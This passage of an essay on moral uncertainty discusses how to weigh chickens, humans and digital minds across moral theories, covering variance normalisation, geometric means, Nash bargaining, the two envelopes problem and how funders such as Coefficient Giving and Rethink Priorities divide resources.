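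MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a scale that gives equally probable theories an "equal say". They reject the zero-one rule because of cases like Sophie's. Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. On the zero-one scale, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she must tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

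They prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. A theory that puts nearly every option at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range, so this method scales down its values. In the two-elephant example, if the options are to spare nobody, the human, the elephants or everyone, equalising the variance gives the same tie as the zero-one rule.

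MacAskill and colleagues would calculate the variance over all the options a person might face, weighted by how likely the person thought each option was before having any evidence. They show that using only the options currently available can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. But hardly anyone could say where saving a chicken stands among all possible options, and MacAskill and colleagues accept that their method is more a standard of correctness than a practical procedure.

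It is also hard to see how a theory, unlike a person, can be treated unfairly. If chickens matter nearly as much as people, the world contains far more value than if they hardly matter, and this implication of the human unit seemed correct to Karnofsky. Equalising the theories removes that difference, so it is a poor way to find out how much a chicken matters. It is still reasonable for someone who thinks the difference was never real, or who wants to stop improbable theories with huge stakes from dominating decisions.

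### Averaging the ratios differently

Grilo proposed using a geometric mean for chickens, which raises each ratio to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. With Grilo's figures, a human is worth 389^(1/12) × 3.01^(11/12), or about 4.5 chickens. Starting from the inverse ratios gives 1/4.5, or about 0.22 of a human per chicken, which is the same exchange rate.

Shiller's objection implies that the ratios leave out a number, k. Here, k is how many times more a human's welfare is worth if the neuron model is true than if it is false. Each way of averaging amounts to choosing a value for k.

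| Method | Value of a chicken, in humans | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| Human as the unit | 0.305 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.22 | 5.6 |
| Chicken as the unit | 0.028 | 129 |

Nobody has offered a reason to think that human welfare is 5.6 times greater if the neuron model is true. The figure comes entirely from the formula, and it would change if the probabilities changed, even if humans and chickens stayed the same.

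St. Jules called the geometric mean "unprincipled" and pointed out that any chance that chickens feel nothing, however small, makes the whole mean zero. Setting the zeros aside and averaging afterwards makes the answer depend on the unit again. Grilo replied that no model should give exactly zero, and that geometric means had done better than ordinary means at combining predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. But that comparison relied on checking forecasts against what happened, which can't be done for the moral weight of a chicken.

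### A parliament of theories

Tomasik considers accepting both theories of brain size at once. On Reducing Suffering, he writes a being's weight as f(s) + w, where f(s) grows with brain size and w is the same for every individual. He might choose w so that one human's suffering counts as much as that of thousands of insects. Someone who has settled on a value for w has nothing left to average. But if w might be either 1 or 10¹⁰⁰, the larger value dominates the average and brain size hardly matters. Dividing every weight by w expresses the same two possibilities in another unit, and brain size then dominates the average.

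He prefers to let the theories bargain as delegates in a "moral parliament". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, made the idea precise using the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. (They trace the parliament to Nick Bostrom and others in the paper's 2024 journal version.) For two theories, the rule is to choose the option a that maximises

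(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

Here u is the value of the option on each theory, p is the theory's probability, and d is the value of the "disagreement point", the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. Multiplying all of one theory's values by 1,000 multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change. The rule therefore avoids Tomasik's objection that the scale of a moral theory is arbitrary.

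It also explains why people like to divide their donations. Suppose James has a fixed budget to split between poverty and animal welfare. He assigns probability p to a theory that strongly favours poverty and 1 − p to one that strongly favours animal welfare. Suppose also that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, and that each theory's disagreement point is the whole budget going to the cause it favours less. If λ is the share for poverty, the score is proportional to λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p), which is highest when λ = p. So if James is 70% confident in the first theory, he gives 70% of his budget to poverty. Maximising expected value would usually send the whole budget to one cause.

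Under this rule, James could equally well toss a weighted coin and give everything to the winner instead of splitting his donation, because the expected value on each theory is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept the coin. They also admit that there is no obvious way to choose the disagreement point, since no real negotiation could break down. In the case of the three elephants, if each theory's disagreement point is the rescue it ranks lower, the rule recommends a fair coin toss between the human and the elephants. If the disagreement point is that the bystander does nothing, the rule recommends sparing the elephants for certain.

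Results also depend on how many decisions the delegates consider together. In another example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to helping homeless people or to preventing human extinction. One theory gives most weight to preventing extinction and the other to not killing. If the delegates settle each question separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each. If they settle them together, each delegate gives way on the question that matters less to their theory, so Jenny doesn't kill and donates to preventing extinction. The second result is clearly better, but nobody can bargain over every decision of a lifetime at once.

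The best argument for bargaining is that it limits the influence of improbable theories with enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who devotes her life to insects because there are about 10¹⁹ of them, although she is almost sure they feel nothing. Bargaining tends to give such an improbable theory little influence, though the theory can still prevail if the disagreement point is unfavourable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge bargaining worse overall than at least one version of maximising expected value.

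### The cost of having no exchange rate

Bargaining still involves exchange rates. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on combining moral theories, classes the Nash bargaining solution as another way to put theories on a common scale. That scale depends on the options, so it can change from one decision to the next. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) shows what can go wrong when people make each decision without a stable scale.

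Suppose a donor thinks theories A and B are equally likely, and is about to read an argument that will raise the probability of one of them to 60%. The donor doesn't know which one. After reading it, the donor will choose between a bold option, which scores 5 on the theory that became more likely and 1 on the other, and a safe option, which scores 4 on both. Each theory has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a theory.

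A donor who follows the more probable theory will always choose the bold option. If A is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour A, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on A, while the safe plan has a value of 4. The same is true on B. Both theories therefore rank the donor's plan below the safe plan, which was available from the start.

Gustafsson shows that the zero-one rule and variance fail in the same way if they are applied only to the available options, because with two options both amount to following the more probable theory. Nash bargaining also fails if the delegates bargain afresh after the argument and each delegate's disagreement point is the option it likes less. The donor then chooses the bold option with 60% probability, and the plan is worth 3.64 on each theory.

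A fixed exchange rate prevents this. Let r be the value of one unit on theory B in units of theory A. If the argument favours A, the bold option has the higher expected value only if r is less than 1/2, and if it favours B, only if r is more than 2. No single rate gives the bold option the higher expected value in both cases, so a donor who keeps to one rate never follows the inferior plan.

One reply is that the donor could choose a plan before reading the argument and stick to it. Nash bargaining over whole plans would select the safe one. Contracts between theories might do the same, and Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* includes contracts about the future. Gustafsson objects that such a donor would be ignoring new moral evidence, and he sees no reason why plans made at one particular moment should have special authority. He similarly objects to calculating variance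 from a person's original beliefs, because he thinks those beliefs should not determine what it is conscientious to do now.

That objection seems too quick, because the donor had already considered the argument when making the plan, and both theories recommended committing to it. A commenter who discussed a similar case with St. Jules preferred to act as if they had made the commitment they would have wanted to make. St. Jules was reluctant to do this because the donor could predict regretting it whichever way the evidence turned out.

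Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected value may still be the best approach, even if the exchange rate is arbitrary. He doubts that even a universal scale of moral value would remove the arbitrariness. Two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every choice even though everything matters twice as much on one as on the other, and no argument for utilitarianism favours either. Consistency therefore requires keeping the rate fixed but doesn't determine what it should be. Someone who always sets k at 1 and someone who always sets it at 4 both avoid Gustafsson's objection, but the first spares the two elephants and the second spares the human.

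## What follows for dividing resources among humans, animals and digital minds?

A donor choosing between helping people and helping chickens has to decide how much a chicken counts relative to a person, or find a way to divide the money without deciding that. Holden Karnofsky described this difficulty in 2018 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and contrasted two views. On the animal-inclusive view, most of the fish, birds and mammals that donors can help cheaply count for at least 1% as much as a human. On the human-centric view, they effectively count for nothing.

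Karnofsky's method A measures everything in human lives improved. A chicken is then worth at least 0.01 of a human on the animal-inclusive view and 0 on the human-centric view. A donor who gives the animal-inclusive view a 10% chance should therefore value a chicken at 0.001 of a human or more. That is probably enough to send a great deal of money to animals, since a dollar reaches far more chickens than people. Method B measures everything in chicken lives improved. A human is then worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. If that number is a trillion, a donor who gives the human-centric view only a 10% chance should value a human at 100 billion chickens or more on average, with almost all of that value coming from the human-centric view.

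Karnofsky found method A more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it.

### Separate budgets

Karnofsky's alternative was to divide the money into "buckets" and spend each by the standards of one worldview, meaning a mix of moral values, factual beliefs and views about method. The simplest version gives half the money to each side. He called this "blunt and unprincipled" but thought it a useful starting point.

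Karnofsky had other reasons besides the choice of unit. Some people hold the human-centric view because they distrust explicit estimates of moral weight that rest mostly on ignorance. Treating their distrust as one more probability in an expected value calculation presupposes the method they doubt. Karnofsky also expected that a single scale would send nearly all the money to animal causes, then a very small field. He feared that the organisation would lose influence with other donors and find it harder to change course later.

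Karnofsky gave an example in which comparing all options on a single scale seems to give the wrong answer. A donor has $100 million. Cage-free reforms improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and the best ordinary health charities improve one human-year for every $500. If a chicken-year counts for 0.5% of a human-year, the reforms are equivalent to improving 5 human-years per dollar, which is 2,500 times as much as the charities achieve. The donor then hears of a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human-years for $1 million. That is 1,000 times better than the usual health grant, but less than half as good as the reforms. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway, because it would do an extraordinary amount of good on one plausible view and sacrifice only a modest amount on the other. A donor who had reserved a bucket of money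 for human welfare would fund it.

Separate budgets still imply an exchange rate. In Karnofsky's example, moving a dollar from the ordinary health charities to the reforms gives up 1/500 of a human-year and gains 1,000 chicken-years. A donor with a single exchange rate would fund both only if a human-year were worth exactly 500,000 chicken-years. Defenders of separate budgets can answer that no such rate exists. That answer is good if the two views disagree about morality, but poor if they disagree about how much a hen suffers, because ordinary probabilities can handle that. Karnofsky left open how far to treat worldviews as rival agents and how far as factual hypotheses. He also wanted to allow trades between budgets, so that more money would go to a worldview when it had unusually good opportunities.

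### The thousandfold claim

*Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenged the resulting budget. Open Philanthropy had spent an average of 17% of its yearly funding for present-day problems on animals. Using Rethink Priorities' moral weights, the post estimated that cage-free campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best health charities. Even if further campaigns were only a tenth as cost-effective as the average one, they would still be 100 times as cost-effective as the charities. A donor could cancel the whole factor of 1,000 by holding both that pleasure and pain make up only 1% of human welfare and that a unit of welfare matters ten times as much in a human.

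Emily, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied that the organisation estimated the gap to be within a factor of ten, which was inside the margin of error. It used lower moral weights than Rethink's, drawing partly on past work by Luke Muehlhauser, who had studied animal consciousness for Open Philanthropy. But the weights explained only part of the disagreement. Emily thought the next animal grant would be about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis the critics relied on, because funders had already funded many of the best opportunities. Open Philanthropy also assumed a narrower welfare range. She did not want to publish precise figures while the organisation was so unsure of them. Each area had its own bar for grants, and the organisation had not decided whether the last dollar in each should do equal good.

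Muehlhauser's figures also raise the two envelopes problem. A commenter fitted probability distributions to the ranges Muehlhauser guessed in 2018 and got average moral weights close to or above 1, higher than Rethink's medians. Shulman pointed out that Muehlhauser had warned against using the numbers as expected weights, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. Muehlhauser called them "extremely made up". Whether the organisation's weights are lower than Rethink's may therefore depend on how one summarises his guesses.

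### Why a large multiplier can mislead

Suppose that programme B does more than 100 times as much good as programme A on some unusual but credible assumptions. Then it seems that anyone who gives those assumptions at least a 1% chance should choose B, even if B does no good when they are false.

The forum post on multiplier arguments, from 2024, exposes the error with two identical programmes. Each does either 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, at even odds and independently of the other. There is a 25% chance that B does 1,000 times as much good as A, a 50% chance that they do the same, and a 25% chance that B does a thousandth as much. The expected ratio is

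E(B/A) = ¼ × 1,000 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1/1,000 ≈ 250.5

which looks like an overwhelming reason to choose B. But switching from A to B is as likely to lose 999 units as to gain 999, so the expected difference is zero. Swapping the labels gives an equally impressive argument for A.

The multiplier argument is valid if A does the same amount of good on every assumption. That may not hold when A helps people and B helps animals, because the views that favour helping people also tend to be the ones on which human lives matter most. In the post's example, hedonism has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, a health programme does 1 unit of good and an animal programme does 500. If it is false, the health programme does 1,000 and the animal programme does 1. The health programme does more good on average, 500.5 units against 250.5, even though the average ratio of the animal programme's good to the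 health programme's is about 250.

These numbers imply that animal suffering hardly matters if hedonism is false, but most people who reject hedonism don't believe that. Shiller's version keeps the value of pain the same on both views, and the health programme then averages 500.5, only slightly more than the animal programme's 500. A donor who was 51% confident in hedonism instead of 50% would prefer the animal programme, because the health programme's average would fall to about 490, below the animal programme's 500.

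Either way, the health programme comes out ahead only because it does 1,000 times as much good if hedonism is false as it does if hedonism is true. The 2023 critics thought such a large factor absurd. If human welfare were 1,000 times greater than hedonists believe, they argued, a world in which hundreds of people drown in lava could be good on balance because one person enjoys love, knowledge and friendship. This is a strong objection to the claim that friendship matters vastly more than agony, but a weaker one to using a large factor for a health programme that saves lives. According to the multiplier post, it is unclear whether the people saved will have more pleasure than pain, but much clearer that they want to live. Saving them might therefore do very little good if hedonism is true, so the factor could be large even if friendship isn't worth hundreds of people's agony.

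### Two funders' answers

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It still divides its money among worldviews. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four, which emphasise global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the inclusion of animals. It says it generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without a precise formula.

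Coefficient Giving rejects any common unit of value, such as the value of saving a human life today. In its view, worldviews can differ on what kind of thing matters as well as how much. Some people would say that treating human and animal suffering equally misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering. If they are right, human pain matters for different reasons on different worldviews, and Shiller's method of equating its value across them no longer applies. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that this position is controversial and that its giving will not maximise good by any single standard. It adds that dividing the money could make sense even on one scale, since each area eventually runs out of excellent opportunities. Its largest grant ever, made jointly with the charity evaluator GiveWell, provides $276 million for malaria nets, and under separate budgets nobody has to show that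 the nets do more good than campaigns for hens.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that does make such comparisons. Its *Methodology* gives a weight of 1 to a year that a person lives with a disability, and measures a year of suffering averted for a chicken or a shrimp against that unit. Different worldviews set different animal weights. Six methods of combining the worldviews each produce a division of the whole budget, and the fund averages the results. The choice of unit affects any method that adds up the worldviews' scores without rescaling them, because those scores assume Karnofsky's method A. Nash bargaining is unaffected because it ignores the scale of each worldview's scores. The average therefore combines some divisions that depend on the human unit with others that do not.

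The model also separates the chance that an animal feels anything from how much its welfare counts if it does. A chicken with a 50% chance of mattering as much as a human has the same expected weight as one that certainly matters half as much. But helping the first chicken might do no good, so a risk-averse worldview will give that option a lower score, a difference that a single moral weight would hide.

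When the Cross-Cause Fund launched, animal welfare received 46% of the recommended allocation. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round distributed more than $700,000. Rethink Priorities acknowledges in its *Frequently asked questions* that small changes in the weights of invertebrates can shift the division substantially. Grilo complained that the fund's public quiz offered no animal weights between zero and a setting on which a shrimp counts for 0.1% of a human. Weighting by neurons would fall in that gap, giving a shrimp about a millionth of a human's weight. Rethink Priorities answered that the quiz was a simplification and that an advanced version accepts other weights.

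### Minds of unknown size

The fund may later cover digital minds, which are artificial systems that could matter morally for their own sake. It is hard to say even whether such a mind would have more or less welfare than a person, so the choice of unit could matter far more than it does for chickens.

Suppose that an AI system is worth either 1,000 humans or a thousandth of one, at even odds. Measured in human units, the system is worth about 500 humans on average. Measured in AI units, a human is worth about 500 AI systems on average, which makes the system worth about 0.002 of a human. The two answers differ by a factor of 250,000. Shulman objected that measuring in human units lets insects outweigh people, but it also favours any other mind of very uncertain weight, including an enormous mind.

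Let k be a human's worth if the AI system counts for little, divided by a human's worth if the system counts for a lot. The system is worth (1,000 + k/1,000) / (1 + k) humans. Using the human as the unit makes k equal to 1, and using the AI system as the unit makes it a million. The human and the system are worth the same if k is 1,000.

The argument from introspection supports a k of 1 here as much as for chickens, since a headache feels the same whatever is true of computers. But the resulting figure of 500 is half of the highest value in the example, so if that value had been a million humans, the answer would have been 500,000. Better evidence could narrow the range, but Shiller would not extend the Moral Weight Project's method directly to non-biological systems. Similar behaviour suggests similar feelings in animals partly because they share our ancestry and much of our neuroanatomy,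 whereas a program that has learned from human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any.

### One large mind or many small ones

Shulman is concerned that people will undervalue large minds. He imagines an AI that directs billions of robot bodies as a single mind, using as much computation as all of humanity. If the same robots ran separately, they would count as billions of individuals. He would not want to estimate the single mind's welfare at a millionth or a billionth of their combined welfare, and would hesitate to put it as low as a half or a tenth. A society that undervalued large minds might assign the unpleasant work to them and the pleasant work to tiny minds. It would then record little suffering, even if the large minds suffered greatly. Shulman compares this potential "moral catastrophe" to ignoring the welfare of every mind that is not made of proteins.

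St. Jules replied that integration need not reduce a mind's value. He argued that feelings and desires in an animal's brain depend on high-level interpretations of what is happening, so they arise only once or a few times, after the brain has integrated most of the information. Engineers could build the same functions into an AI at many levels, so he finds conscious subsystems more plausible in future AI than in animals. He and Shulman still disagree about whether performing the same function with more neurons makes a mind matter more.

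The choice of unit also matters when a being's subsystems might be subjects of experience. In another invented example, one theory holds that a person and an AI system each contain one subject. A rival theory holds that the person contains 1,000 subjects and the system a million. Every subject has the same welfare on both theories, and the theories are equally likely. If the person's total value is the unit, the system is worth either 1 or 1,000 people, an average of 500.5. If a single subject's value is the unit, the person is worth an average of 500.5 units and the system 500,000.5, so the system is worth about 999 people. Using the whole person as the unit instead of a single subject roughly halves the system's weight.

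Existing technology makes it hard to count individual digital minds. One model on one cluster of chips could act as a hundred virtual friends for a hundred users. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, treats that as a hundred minds because he bases his count on the relationships users see, not on the hardware. On this basis, he expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His definition relies on apparent traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, and leaves open whether the systems feel anything.

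Shiller also gives systems a "degree of mindedness". A system scores 1, 2 or 3 on each of five traits, and its degree is the squared total divided by 225. A total of 10 gives 44%, about twice the 22% for a total of 7. He doesn't propose this as a measure of welfare, and it would make a poor moral weight because a system with the lowest possible score on every trait would get 11%, and none could exceed 100%, which rules out Shulman's giant mind. Measuring welfare would require knowing how future systems will work. Even then, different theories could give different answers for a system that had strong desires but few conscious experiences.

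Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed experts anyway, asking how long after the first digital mind the welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of 1,000, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of digital minds by 2050, and that a surprising number thought their total welfare capacity could match a trillion humans' within ten years of the first one. He cautions that people who take the idea of digital minds seriously are more likely to work in the field. The survey question also uses humans as the unit, so respondents need an exchange rate between human and digital welfare to answer it.

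A high moral weight is not enough to justify spending. If, as far as a donor can tell, a change to an AI system is equally likely to help or harm it by the same amount, the expected benefit is zero even if the system is worth 500 humans. Birnbaum initially thought digital minds might be a top priority, but became more sceptical after a conference on AI welfare because the available ways to help seemed weak. Researchers have no reliable indicators of consciousness in AI, and little idea what would be good or bad for a conscious system. By contrast, he cites a 2019 estimate that corporate campaigns for chickens affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar. He also notes that probably fewer than 50 people work full-time on digital minds, so early research could be unusually valuable. Good Ventures initially declined to fund research on whether digital minds matter morally, according to *An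 update from Good Ventures*, but later said it was open to supporting such work.
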